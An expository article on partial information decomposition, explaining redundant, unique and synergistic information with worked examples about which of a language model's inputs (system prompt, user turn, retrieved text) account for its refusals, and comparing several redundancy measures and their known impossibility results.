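# Partial information decomposition of a model's behaviour: redundant, unique and synergistic contributions of its inputs

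## What it means to divide information among inputs

Partial information decomposition (PID) is a method in information theory that splits the information several inputs provide about an output into parts. Some of the information may be available from every input, some from one input alone, and some only from the inputs in combination. Williams and Beer proposed the method in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010). Researchers have since used it to study brains, artificial neural networks, gene regulation and labour markets (Liardi, Down and colleagues, *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, 2026). In PID, the inputs are called sources, the output is called the target, and each part is called an atom.

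A language model often receives input from several sources at once. The company that runs the product writes a system prompt containing standing instructions. The user writes a request, called the user turn. The software may also fetch documents, called the retrieved context, and place them next to the request. If the model refuses to answer, we can ask which of these three parts accounts for the refusal.

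A common approach is to use a saliency method, which scores each part of one input by its effect on the output. The scores usually come from gradients (how fast the output changes as that part changes) or from attention (the weights the model places on different parts of its input). This ranks the words or passages in a single conversation, but several of these methods have known failures.

PID instead measures how much knowing each source would reduce an observer's uncertainty about whether the model refuses, averaged over a collection of conversations. The result therefore depends on what varies across the collection. If every conversation opens with the same system prompt, the prompt carries zero bits of information about refusals, even if the model would never refuse without it. Timme and Lapish (2018) similarly warn experimenters in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*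 that if all trials use the same stimulus, an analysis cannot detect how a neuron's response depends on it.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a variable. For a target $Y$ whose possible values $y$ have probabilities $p(y)$, it is

$$H(Y)=\sum_y p(y)\log_2\frac{1}{p(y)}.$$

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, which is roughly the number of yes/no questions needed to learn how the coin landed. A model that refuses half of all requests also has 1 bit of entropy in its refusals. One that refuses a tenth of them has only 0.47 bits, since guessing that it will answer is usually right.

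Mutual information is the drop in that uncertainty when the observer learns another variable:

$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid X),$$

where $H(Y\mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains in $Y$ given $X$. Timme and Lapish use a pair of coins that are each fair but land the same way up 80% of the time. A look at one coin leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the other, so their mutual information is 0.28 bits. The quantity is symmetric, and it equals zero only when the two variables are independent, so it picks up relationships of any shape, where a correlation coefficient can miss the nonlinear ones. It has no direction, though. As Timme and Lapish point out, a finding that two neurons share 0.05 bits leaves open whether one excites or inhibits the other. In the same way, 0.28 bits between system prompts and refusals would leave open which prompts make refusals more likely.

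Conditional mutual information is the mutual information between two variables for an observer who already knows a third:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=H(X\mid Z)-H(X\mid Y,Z).$$

The third variable can lower the figure or raise it. Take three coins that always land alike: any two of them share 1 bit, but given the third they share 0 bits, because the third has already revealed everything. Now take two independent fair coins and a third that shows heads whenever at least one of them does. The two independent coins share 0 bits, yet given the third they share 0.19 bits. (If the third shows heads and the first shows tails, the second must be heads.)

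All of this also applies to several sources taken together. Two sources with two values each form one combined variable with four values, and $I(Y;X_1,X_2)$ is the mutual information between that combined variable and the target. It is harder to determine how much of this total each source supplies.

### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Classical information theory has no quantity that cleanly separates information repeated across inputs from information available only when the inputs are combined. Liardi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two letters. If the sender writes the same message in both, the recipient can read either one. If one letter holds an encrypted message and the other explains how to decrypt it, the recipient needs both.

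Three simple cases show what the atoms mean. In each, the sources are the system prompt and either the user turn or the retrieved context. In the first case, an operator flags confidential material with the same notice in the system prompt and the retrieved document. Half of all conversations have both notices, the other half have neither, and the model refuses exactly when the notices are present. The system prompt alone gives 1 bit of information about whether the model refuses. The retrieved document alone also gives 1 bit, and the two together still give only 1 bit. That bit is redundant information because an observer can get it from either source.

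Suppose instead that the model refuses exactly when the user asks for somebody's home address, which half of users do, and that the system prompts differ only in the tone they require. The user turn then gives 1 bit of information about whether the model refuses, the system prompt gives 0 bits, and the two together give 1 bit. The whole bit is unique information, meaning that only one source provides it.

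The remaining case is exclusive-or (XOR), a function whose output is 1 when its two binary inputs differ. Suppose the system prompt assigns the assistant to one of a company's two departments, the user asks for a file from one of them, and the model refuses when the departments differ. Both departments are chosen independently and with equal probability. An observer who sees only the system prompt expects a refusal half of the time, whichever department it names, so the prompt alone gives 0 bits about whether the model will refuse. The user turn alone also gives 0 bits. Together they determine whether it refuses, which gives 1 bit of synergistic information.

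Real systems presumably mix redundant, unique and synergistic information. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies PID to the successive steps of a language model's reasoning, and introduces PID with an example that has all three kinds. The target is three independent fair bits. One source holds the first bit, the second bit, and a scrambled version of the third. The other source holds the second bit and the key to the scrambling. The first bit is unique to the first source, the second is redundant, and the third is synergistic.

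### Three equations and four unknowns

Write $R$ for the redundant information, $U_1$ and $U_2$ for the unique information of each source, and $S$ for the synergistic information. A single source can supply its unique part and the redundant part, and nothing else. The two sources together supply everything. Hence

$$I(Y;X_1)=U_1+R$$

$$I(Y;X_2)=U_2+R$$

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2)=U_1+U_2+R+S.$$

These equations already explain why the obvious measures of a source's contribution go wrong. Mutual information between one source and the target includes the redundant part, so in the case of the duplicated notice each source gets credit for the same bit and the credits add up to 2 bits out of 1. Conditional mutual information avoids that and runs into the opposite difficulty. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives

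$$I(Y;X_1\mid X_2)=U_1+S,$$

a relation that Halder and colleagues also use. What the user turn adds once the observer knows the system prompt is therefore a blend of what only the user turn has and what the two have jointly. With the duplicated notice each source adds nothing to the other, and both score zero. In the XOR case each adds 1 bit to the other, and the scores again come to 2 bits out of 1.

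The left-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, which anyone can calculate from the joint probabilities. The right-hand sides hold four unknowns. Once somebody picks a value for $R$, the rest follows:

$$U_1=I(Y;X_1)-R,\qquad U_2=I(Y;X_2)-R,$$

$$S=I(Y;X_1,X_2)-I(Y;X_1)-I(Y;X_2)+R.$$

Each extra bit of redundancy $R$ takes one bit from each unique atom and adds one bit to synergy $S$. Redundancy and synergy rise together because the total is fixed. The unique atoms lose two bits between them and $R$ gains only one, so $S$ must gain the other.

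The usual further requirement is that no atom be negative. This confines $R$ to a range, as Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) set out in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, building on an earlier observation by Goodwell and Kumar. $R$ is at most the smaller of $I(Y;X_1)$ and $I(Y;X_2)$, and at least the larger of zero and $I(Y;X_1)+I(Y;X_2)-I(Y;X_1,X_2)$. The range is a single point exactly when one source has no information about the target, or none beyond what the other has. All three simple cases meet this condition, which is why nobody disputes their atoms.

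In other cases, the mutual informations leave the decomposition uncertain. Suppose the model computes a logical AND, refusing only when the system prompt bans a topic and the user asks about it, and each of these happens independently half of the time. Each source gives 0.311 bits of information about whether the model refuses, and the pair gives 0.811 bits. If the redundancy $R$ is 0, each source has 0.311 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.189 bits. If $R$ is 0.311, neither source has any unique information and the synergy is 0.5 bits. The sources are independent of each other, which suggests that $R$ is 0. But they play identical roles, and the absence of either a ban or a question about the topic is enough to rule out a refusal, which suggests that $R$ is 0.311. Van Santen and colleagues regard both values as defensible, since the three mutual informations do not determine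 whether the 0.311 bits from one source have the same content as the 0.311 bits from the other.

Two systems can have the same mutual information values but intuitively need different decompositions. In the first system, the target is two independent fair bits, and each source holds one of them. In the second, the target consists of a letter and a digit. Both sources contain the letter, each also contains its own random bit, and the digit is the XOR of those two bits. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) calls this system RdnXor. Intuitively, the first system has two unique bits, while RdnXor has one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. Yet in both systems, each source gives 1 bit about the target and the pair gives 2 bits. Any rule that used only these three numbers would assign both systems the same atoms, and so would get at least one of them wrong.

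| System | $I(Y;X_1)$ | $I(Y;X_2)$ | $I(Y;X_1,X_2)$ | Possible values of $R$ | $R-S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One source only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| AND | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0 to 0.311 | −0.189 |
| Two separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| RdnXor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Three-bit example of Halder and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 to 1 | 0 |

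Some conclusions hold for any value of $R$. The difference $U_1-U_2$ always equals $I(Y;X_1)-I(Y;X_2)$, so the source with more information about the target also has more unique information, by the same amount. Whether the source with less information has any unique information often depends on the value of $R$.

### Why redundancy minus synergy is not enough

The difference between redundancy and synergy is likewise independent of the choice. Its name is interaction information, or co-information, and the three equations give it directly:

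$$I(Y;X_1)+I(Y;X_2)-I(Y;X_1,X_2)=R-S.$$

A positive value means that redundancy outweighs synergy, and a negative value means the reverse, though many writers, including Williams and Beer, use the opposite sign. Because it can be computed from mutual information alone, it was long the standard way to study how two sources interact.

The weakness of interaction information is that it measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy. RdnXor has one bit of each, so its interaction information is zero, the same as for two separate bits that do not interact. Griffith and Koch note that the two quantities cancel at every value of the target, not just on average. Interaction information is also zero in the three-bit example of Halder and colleagues. It is even harder to interpret with three sources, such as a system prompt, a user turn and retrieved context. Williams and Beer compare two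 such cases in which it is +1 bit. In one, three sources each copy the target, which is pure redundancy. In the other, the target records whether an odd number of three independent bits equal 1, which is pure synergy.

Neuroscientists used this kind of subtraction about a decade before PID. In *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, Brenner, Strong and colleagues studied H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the blowfly's visual system. They showed a fly the same ten seconds of motion 350 times and measured how much information the timing of the neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, carried about the motion. A single spike carried 1.53 bits. At the average rate of 37 spikes a second, independent spikes would have carried 56 bits a second, but the whole sequence carried 75. To find the source of the surplus, Brenner and colleagues took the information in a pair of spikes and subtracted the information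 in each spike separately. Pairs very close together in time showed a synergy of up to about 130%, while pairs somewhat further apart showed a mild redundancy of 10–20%. In terms of PID's atoms, these figures reflect the difference between synergy and redundancy, so a pair that looks mildly redundant may also carry some synergy.

Williams and Beer were dissatisfied with this signed number because it is hard to say what it would mean for one variable to provide negative information about another. They asked how much information two sources provide about a target in total, and how each source contributes to that total. Mutual information already gave them the total. To find the contributions, they defined redundancy separately, which supplied the missing fourth number. The equations then yielded the other atoms, none of them negative. Later researchers mostly kept the equations but disputed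 the definition of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010, with no consensus on which is best.

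## How redundancy is defined and why the definitions disagree

A PID measure is a rule for setting the number that the three equations leave undetermined, usually the redundancy or the unique information. In the AND case above, the four combinations of ban and question are equally likely, and only one ends in a refusal. Each source alone gives 0.311 bits, and the two together give 0.811. Five PID measures give three different answers for this case.

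### Taking the smaller amount of information

Williams and Beer's own measure, $I_{\min}$, starts from what a source reveals about one particular outcome $y$ of the target:

$$I(X;Y=y)=\sum_x p(x\mid y)\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

For each outcome it takes the less informative source, and then it averages over outcomes:

$$I_{\min}(X_1,X_2;Y)=\sum_y p(y)\,\min_i I(X_i;Y=y).$$

The idea is that an observer who holds either source, no matter which, gets at least this much information about each outcome.

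In the AND case, a refusal implies that the system prompt contained the ban. The ban raises the probability of a refusal from 1/4 to 1/2, which gives 1 bit. If the model answers, the probability that there was no ban is 2/3, and the absence of a ban raises the probability of an answer from 3/4 to 1 (0.415 bits). The probability that there was a ban is 1/3, and a ban lowers the probability of an answer from 3/4 to 1/2 (−0.585 bits). The average for an answer is 0.082 bits. The figures for the user turn are the same, so taking the minimum changes nothing, and the redundancy is $\tfrac14(1)+\tfrac34(0.082)=0.311$ bits. Neither source has unique information, and the synergy is 0.5 bits.

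Minimum mutual information (MMI) skips the separate outcomes and compares the two totals:

$$R=\min\{I(Y;X_1),\,I(Y;X_2)\}.$$

According to Liardi and colleagues, Barrett proposed minimum mutual information as a redundancy measure for Gaussian variables. It is the largest value redundancy can take without making any unique information negative, and in the AND case it is again 0.311 bits.

The two measures differ when the sources are informative about different outcomes. Suppose a model refuses, answers or asks for clarification, each a third of the time. One source reveals only whether the model refuses, and the other only whether it asks for clarification. Each source gives 0.918 bits about the outcome, so the MMI redundancy is 0.918 bits. $I_{\min}$ is lower, at 0.585 bits, because the second source gives less information than the first about refusals, and the first gives less than the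 second about requests for clarification.

The best-known objection to $I_{\min}$ concerns the earlier system of two separate bits, usually called the two-bit copy because the target copies its sources. The target could be a log entry that records whether the system prompt had a ban and whether the user asked about the subject. Each source raises the probability of the correct entry from 1/4 to 1/2, whatever the entry is, so $I_{\min}$ is 1 bit, with no unique information and 1 bit of synergy. Yet one source shows only whether there was a ban, and the other shows only whether the user asked. Soon after the measure appeared, Harder and colleagues objected that $I_{\min}$ depends on how much information each source carries, regardless of whether it is the same information. Bertschinger and colleagues also found that recording the target in more detail can reduce the redundancy.

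MMI has the same defect in its simplest form. It uses only each source's mutual information with the target, so it cannot distinguish the two-bit copy from RdnXor, where the sources actually share a letter. A high MMI redundancy may therefore mean only that two sources are about equally informative. MMI is still one of the most widely used measures because it is quick to compute and easy to interpret.

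### Comparing what each source is useful for

The BROJA measure is named after Bertschinger, Rauh, Olbrich, Jost and Ay. Griffith and Koch arrived at the same measure independently. The measure starts from unique information and is motivated by decision theory. A source has unique information if an observer could make some decision about the target better with that source than with the other one.

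Suppose an operator flags conversations for review, gaining 3 points for each flagged refusal and losing 1 point for each flagged answer. Without either source, the best average score is 0. With the system prompt alone, the operator flags every conversation that has a ban. Half of those are refusals, so the score is 0.5 points per conversation. With the user turn alone, the score is also 0.5. Other payoffs would change the numbers but never separate the sources, because each one leaves the operator with a refusal probability of 0 half of the time and 1/2 the other half. BROJA therefore assigns no unique information to either. (With both sources, the operator flags only refusals and scores 0.75.)

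This reasoning uses only the relationship of each source to the target. BROJA accordingly assumes that unique information depends on the pairs $(X_1,Y)$ and $(X_2,Y)$ and on nothing else. Let $\Delta$ be the set of all joint distributions $Q$ that keep both pairs as they are. Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, state the definition as

$$U_1=\min_{Q\in\Delta} I_Q(X_1;Y\mid X_2).$$

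The minimum makes sense because conditional mutual information equals $U_1+S$, and within $\Delta$, $U_1$ stays fixed while the synergy $S$ can change. If synergy is never negative, the smallest conditional mutual information is an upper limit on $U_1$. BROJA sets $U_1$ to that limit, which amounts to assuming that some distribution in $\Delta$ has no synergy.

In the AND case, the pairs leave just one number free: the probability $a$ that the ban and the question are both present but the model answers anyway. The four possible combinations that end in an answer or a refusal then have these probabilities:

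$$Q(0,0,0)=\tfrac14+a,\qquad Q(0,1,0)=Q(1,0,0)=\tfrac14-a,$$

$$Q(1,1,0)=a,\qquad Q(1,1,1)=\tfrac14,$$

where the three positions stand for the ban, the question and the refusal. (The equal pair counts as one combination here.) In the real system $a=0$, and the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits. As $a$ rises to its maximum of 1/4, the mixed conversations disappear, so that the ban is present exactly when the question is. The second source then adds nothing to the first, and the conditional mutual information is 0. This gives $U_1=U_2=0$, $R=0.311$ and $S=0.5$.

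BROJA also gives the result Harder and colleagues wanted for the two-bit copy. The target determines both sources in this example, so $\Delta$ contains only the real distribution. Each source has 1 bit of unique information and the redundancy is 0.

In the AND calculation, the real sources are independent, but the distribution that determines BROJA's answer makes them identical. Liardi and colleagues list several researchers who argue that this artificial correlation inflates redundancy. They also report Ince's argument that the decision problem behind the measure is too restrictive, and that in more general games unique information can depend on more than the two source-target pairs.

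Lyu and colleagues' 2025 paper has a sharper example, which can be restated for refusals. Half of all conversations contain no trigger, and the model answers. The model refuses in the other half, where a trigger appears only in the system prompt (a quarter of all conversations) or only in the user turn (a quarter). Each source identifies refusals that the other cannot identify with certainty, but BROJA gives zero unique information, 0.311 bits of redundancy and 0.689 bits of synergy. The zero correctly reflects that an operator could predict refusals equally well on average from either source alone, but it is a poor guide to which source accounts for a particular refusal.

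### Redrawing one source independently

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2024), in *Explicit Formula for Partial Information Decomposition*, keep the same two pairs as BROJA but choose a different member of $\Delta$. They replace the first source with a copy $X_1'$, drawn afresh for each value of the target without regard to the second source:

$$\Pr(X_1'=x_1,X_2=x_2\mid Y=y)=p(x_1\mid y)\,p(x_2\mid y).$$

Unique information is then $U_1=I(X_1';Y\mid X_2)$, so the redundancy is $R=I(X_1';X_2)$, the information that the copy and the other source share only because both relate to the same target. Lyu and colleagues take inspiration from Judea Pearl's do-calculus, a formal method for reasoning about interventions. They aim to remove the joint effects that make up synergy while preserving each source's own relationship to the target.

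For AND, a refusal still means that both the ban and the question are present. When the model answers, each is absent with probability 2/3, now independently of the other. Both are therefore present in $\tfrac34\times\tfrac19=\tfrac1{12}$ of conversations that end in an answer, so this measure sits at $a=1/12$, between the real system and BROJA's choice. Over all conversations, the copy and the second source are both absent a third of the time, both present a third of the time, and different the remaining third. Their mutual information is

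$$R=1-H(\tfrac13)=1-0.918=0.082\text{ bits},$$

where $H(\tfrac13)$ is the entropy of an event with probability 1/3. Each source has $0.311-0.082=0.230$ bits of unique information before rounding, and the synergy is 0.270 bits. For the example with separate triggers, Lyu and colleagues report 0.074 bits of redundancy and 0.238 bits of unique information for each source, which fits the intuition that each source identifies some refusals alone.

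The measure's formula gives the answer directly, without a search over distributions. Lyu and colleagues (2025) prove that the distribution they construct has the highest entropy of any in $\Delta$. The measure is therefore identical to the "maximum entropy star" that James and colleagues had already studied. Liardi and colleagues list the two separately, and note that, because of a serious flaw, James and colleagues never meant theirs as a full PID measure.

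The flaw appears when both sources are the same. Suppose the system prompt and the retrieved document carry the same notice in half of all conversations, and the model refuses 80% of the time when the notice is present and 20% of the time when it is absent. Either source alone gives 0.278 bits about whether the model refuses, and the second adds nothing, so the only non-negative decomposition has a redundancy of 0.278 bits. But the redrawn copy matches the other source only 68% of the time ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), so the formula gives a redundancy of 0.096 bits, unique information of 0.182 bits for each of the two identical notices, and a synergy of −0.182 bits.

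Lyu and colleagues guarantee non-negative synergy only if the sources fully determine the target, a condition that a language model does not satisfy if it samples its replies at random. They also say that the measure satisfies all of Williams and Beer's axioms, their basic requirements for redundancy. Liardi and colleagues disagree, because they state one of the axioms differently. Both groups require that adding a source should never increase redundancy. Liardi and colleagues add a second clause, that removing a source that duplicates another must leave redundancy unchanged, and the measure fails that clause. In *Closed-Form Gaussian Estimators for Multi-Source Partial Information Decomposition*, Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2026) describe the measure more narrowly, as the only closed-form measure for discrete variables that meets four listed requirements, which do not include the second clause.

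### Counting what both sources rule out

The shared-exclusions measure, by Makkeh and colleagues, begins with single events instead of averages. Ehrlich, Schick-Poland and colleagues (2024), in *Partial Information Decomposition for Continuous Variables based on Shared Exclusions*, explain it by comparison with ordinary mutual information. An observer who knows that $X_1=x_1$ *and* $X_2=x_2$ revises the probability of the outcome $y$, and the logarithm of that revision is the information the event provides. Redundant information is the revision by an observer who knows only that $X_1=x_1$ *or* $X_2=x_2$ (or both):

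$$i_\cap(y;x_1,x_2)=\log_2\frac{p(y\mid X_1=x_1\text{ or }X_2=x_2)}{p(y)}.$$

The redundancy $R$ is the average of this quantity over all events. The "or" statement captures what the sources have in common because it rules out only the possibilities that each source rules out on its own.

The conversation with a ban and a question ends in a refusal. The statement "there is a ban or there is a question" excludes only the conversation with neither. One of the three remaining conversations ends in a refusal, so the probability of a refusal rises from 1/4 to 1/3, a gain of 0.415 bits. The conversation with a question but no ban ends in an answer. The statement "there is no ban or there is a question" leaves three conversations, two of which end in answers, so the probability of an answer falls from 3/4 to 2/3, a loss of 0.170 bits.

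The three equations also hold event by event, so they supply the other atoms for each conversation:

| Ban | Question | Outcome | Redundant | Unique to system prompt | Unique to user turn | Synergistic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Answer | 0.415 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.415 |
| No | Yes | Answer | −0.170 | 0.585 | −0.415 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
| Yes | No | Answer | −0.170 | −0.415 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 0.415 |
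| Yes | Yes | Refusal | 0.415 | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.415 | 2 |
| Average | | | 0.123 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.811 |

The second row shows detail that the averages hide. The user's question on its own makes a refusal more likely, but the model doesn't refuse. The user turn therefore misleads an observer in that conversation, and the absence of a ban corrects the error. This detail is clearly useful to someone investigating a single refusal or leak, but the values still depend on the whole collection of conversations, because every probability in the formula comes from it.

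### How independent sources can be redundant

All five measures find some redundancy in the AND case, even though the ban and the question are independent. Harder and colleagues introduced the distinction between source and mechanistic redundancy, which helps explain this. Source redundancy arises because the sources are correlated, like two copies of the same notice. Mechanistic redundancy arises from the way the target depends on the sources, as it does in an AND. When there is neither a ban nor a question, two observers who each see one source both conclude that the model will answer, but for different reasons.

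The two-bit copy, in which the target is a copy of two independent bits, is a more difficult case. Harder and colleagues held that if a target merely copies its sources, the redundancy should equal the mutual information between the sources, which is zero for independent bits. Liardi and colleagues support this with an example of two processes that each depend on their own past and barely affect each other. If the sources are the two past states and the target is the joint future state, one would expect mostly unique information.

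The opposing argument relabels the target's four values, which need not be pairs of bits, as A, B, C and D. If the target is A, the first source rules out C and D, and the second rules out B and D. An observer with either source therefore knows that D did not happen. The shared exclusions measure counts this as $\log_2\tfrac43=0.415$ bits of redundancy. This will seem absurd to someone who thinks of the target as two separate facts, but may seem natural to someone who thinks of it as one variable with four values.

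The word "mechanistic" also can't be taken fully literally, because all 19 measures in Liardi and colleagues' review depend only on probabilities and give the same result when a variable's values are renamed. Different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities up to such a renaming. A model that internally checks two conditions would therefore have the same atoms as a model that looks up the answer in a table, if their outputs had the same distribution. Chicharro proposes dropping this invariance to renaming so that redundancy can depend on what the target is made of.

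### What a negative atom means

XOR's atoms are beyond dispute only if none may be negative, and shared exclusions allows negative atoms. In the earlier example, the model refuses when the department in the system prompt differs from the one in the user's request. If both departments are Sales, the model answers. The statement "the system prompt says Sales or the user asks for a Sales file" is true of three equally likely combinations, and the departments match in only one of them. Given that statement, the probability of an answer falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The probability of the model's actual response falls by the same amount in every conversation, so the redundancy is −0.585 bits. Each source has 0.585 bits of unique information and the synergy is 0.415 bits, although neither source alone gives any information about refusals.

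Supporters of such measures read negative values as misinformation: what the sources have in common makes the true outcome look less likely. Ordinary mutual information has this feature at the level of single events, as Ehrlich and colleagues point out, since a true clue can point the wrong way. Shared exclusions splits each value into an informative part and a misinformative part, neither of which is negative:

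$$i_\cap=\log_2\frac{1}{P(x_1\text{ or }x_2)}-\log_2\frac{P(y)}{P(y\text{ and }(x_1\text{ or }x_2))}.$$

The informative part measures how much the "or" statement narrows the possibilities, and the misinformative part measures how much of the true outcome's probability the statement wrongly removes. In the AND conversation with a question but no ban, these parts are 0.415 and 0.585 bits. Subtracting the second from the first gives the −0.170 bits in the table.

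This comparison with mutual information supports negative values for single events better than it supports negative averages. A misleading clue can make mutual information negative for a single event, but the average never falls below zero. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, acknowledge that negative atoms are hard to interpret if information means a reduction in uncertainty, though they also prove that requiring atoms to be non-negative conflicts with other familiar properties of information. Ince instead interprets negative atoms as a sign of mechanistic redundancy.

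Lyu and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper that the conditional-independence measure's negative synergy may be reasonable, since cooperation does not always improve a result. This is unconvincing for the repeated notice, because reading the same notice twice misleads nobody. The −0.182 bits of synergy only cancel information that the measure counted as unique to each copy.

### Choosing a measure for the question

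The redundancies below follow from the definitions. "Separate triggers" is the example from Lyu and colleagues' 2025 paper, and "repeated notice" is the case where the model refuses 80% of the time when the notice is present.

| Measure | AND | Two-bit copy | XOR | Separate triggers | Repeated notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $I_{\min}$ | 0.311 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| MMI | 0.311 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.278 |
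| BROJA | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| Shared exclusions | 0.123 | 0.415 | −0.585 | −0.292 | 0.278 |
| Conditional independence | 0.082 | 0 | 0 | 0.074 | 0.096 |

Liardi and colleagues (2026) test 19 measures against about twenty proposed properties. BROJA satisfies the most, 16, and Ince's measure the fewest, 5. This count is a weak reason to prefer BROJA, because many of the properties imply one another and some are requirements that the designers of rival measures deliberately rejected. The review finds that about a quarter of the properties capture the main differences between the measures.

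Liardi and colleagues advise researchers to choose a definition that suits their purpose, and don't name one as best. The choice depends partly on what the atoms are meant to represent. If they are amounts of information that someone could transmit or exploit, negative values have no meaning, which rules out the shared exclusions definition and, for a model with random outputs, the conditional independence definition. If they describe how evidence changes an observer's beliefs from case to case, negative values are acceptable. Ehrlich and colleagues recommend shared exclusions for a system best described as "a memoryless agent acting on an ensemble of states".

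How a measure should be judged also depends on the role of the sources. In what the review calls the camel picture, the sources jointly construct the target, while in the elephant picture they are partial and possibly overlapping observations of a target that already exists. Some apparent faults of a measure show up only when a researcher judges it by the wrong picture. A system prompt and a user turn help to produce a refusal, which fits the camel picture, but an auditor who uses them to predict refusals is closer to the elephant picture.

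For language models, the choice of measure might depend on the question. An auditor deciding whether a monitor needs to read the system prompt as well as the user turn could use BROJA, which defines unique information by its usefulness for decisions. If the system prompt has zero unique information, a monitor that reads only the user turn could do as well at any decision about refusals as one that reads only the system prompt. Reading both may still help, because there may be synergy. An investigator who wants values for individual conversations needs a pointwise measure such as shared exclusions, and must be willing to interpret negative numbers. Shared exclusions is also one of only two among the 19 measures that obey a chain rule for the target, which means that redundancy about whether the model refuses, plus redundancy about the wording of its reply given that, equals redundancy about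 both.

All five measures change smoothly as the probabilities change (they are continuous), which is important when the data are noisy. Only BROJA and conditional independence let researchers add results from independent subsystems, but they provide a full set of atoms only for two sources. $I_{\min}$, MMI and shared exclusions also work for three or more, such as a system prompt, a user turn and a retrieved document.

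## Conflicting requirements and the growth in parts with three or more inputs

No PID measure can have every property that researchers have asked for. Matthias and colleagues proved in December 2025 that three of these properties conflict even with only two sources. Ordinary mutual information satisfies all three, so they seem like modest requirements for PID.

One requirement is that no atom be negative. Another is invariance under relabelling: the atoms stay the same when somebody renames the values of a source or of the target. The third is the chain rule for the target. If the target has two components, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, redundancy must satisfy

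$$R(Y_1,Y_2)=R(Y_1)+R(Y_2\mid Y_1),$$

where the last term is the average redundancy about $Y_2$ for an observer who already knows $Y_1$.

### The same redundancy in two orders

The proof needs only the two-department XOR example, in which the model refuses when the assistant and the requested file belong to different departments. The target is a log entry with two fields, the assistant's department and whether the model refused.

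If we apply the chain rule with the department first, the total redundancy is 0 bits. The user turn gives no information about the assistant's department, so the redundancy about the department is 0. Once the department is known, the system prompt adds no information about the refusal, so that redundancy is also 0.

If the refusal comes first instead, the redundancy about it is 0, because neither source alone gives any information about whether the model refuses. But an observer who knows the outcome can work out the assistant's department from either source. The system prompt names the department, and the user turn implies it. For example, if the user asked for a Sales file and the model refused, the assistant belongs to the other department. Each source gives the full bit about the department, so that bit is redundant and the total redundancy is 1 bit.

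The two calculations differ only in how the fields are ordered, which is a matter of labelling, so their totals should agree, but they don't. Non-negativity fixes the redundancy in each of the four terms because it confines redundancy to the range given earlier, which is a single point for each term.

Allowing negative atoms doesn't resolve the conflict. Matthias and colleagues show that the proof still works if non-negativity is replaced by two much weaker assumptions: a source with no information about the target has no redundancy with any other source, and if two sources each determine the target, all of the information is redundant. A measure that satisfies the chain rule and ignores labels must violate one of these. Shared exclusions violates the first, which is why its redundancy for XOR is negative. So does a measure by Finn and Lizier, which gives 1 bit of redundancy between two sources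 when the target copies one and is independent of the other.

Any two of the original three requirements are compatible. $I_{\min}$ is non-negative and invariant under relabelling, while shared exclusions obeys the chain rule and is invariant under relabelling. To satisfy non-negativity and the chain rule together, Matthias and colleagues built a measure that applies $I_{\min}$ to one component of the target at a time. For the log entry, it gives two unique bits if the department comes first, and one redundant bit plus one synergistic bit if the refusal comes first. Atoms that depend on the order of a log's columns are hard to justify, and Matthias and colleagues consider invariance under relabelling the hardest of the three requirements to give up.

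### The identity property

An older conflict appears only with three or more sources. Harder and colleagues' identity property requires that, when the target is a copy of two sources, their redundancy equals their mutual information. Rauh, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) proved in *Reconsidering unique information* that no measure can satisfy both this property and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every atom non-negative.

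Suppose the retrieved text is an access record that states whether the two departments match, and the target is a log of all three facts. Any two of the facts imply the third, so the log holds only 2 bits. Any two sources are independent, and the log is a relabelled copy of those two, so the identity property sets the redundancy of every pair to 0. But each source alone gives 1 bit about the log, so without redundancy the three sources would give 3 separate bits about a log that holds only 2. Some pair must therefore have nonzero redundancy, which contradicts the identity property.

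Matthias and colleagues re-proved the result from weaker assumptions. They assume the identity property only for independent sources, where it requires zero redundancy, and they drop the axiom that adding a source never increases redundancy. Their proof covers any case with three or more sources. They also state the assumption of invariance under relabelling, which the original proof used without mention. The conflict disappears with two sources, because BROJA has all of these properties in that case.

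Giving up the identity property doesn't make it possible to keep both the chain rule and non-negativity, because Matthias and colleagues prove that those two together imply the identity property. Finn and Lizier had earlier found a conflict involving the identity property and the chain rule, and saw it as a difficulty with the identity property.

### Eighteen atoms for three sources

With three sources, a piece of information can be available by several routes. An observer might get it from the retrieved text alone, and also from the system prompt and user turn together. Williams and Beer's scheme labels each atom with the smallest groups of sources that provide it. No group in a label contains another, because the larger one would be superfluous. This allows 4 labels for two sources and 18 for three, which fall into eight types:

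| Where the information is available | Atoms of this type | Example for refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three sources | 1 | All three contain the same notice, and the model refuses when it is present |
| Either of two particular sources | 3 | Only the user turn and the retrieved text contain the notice |
| One source, or the other two together | 3 | The retrieved record states whether the departments in the system prompt and user turn match |
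| One source only | 3 | The model refuses when the user asks for a home address |
| Any two sources together | 1 | Each source holds a share of a code, and any two shares reveal whether the request is authorised |
| One particular source with either of the others | 3 | The system prompt names the assistant's department, and both other sources name the file's department |
| One particular pair only | 3 | Only the system prompt and the user turn name the departments |
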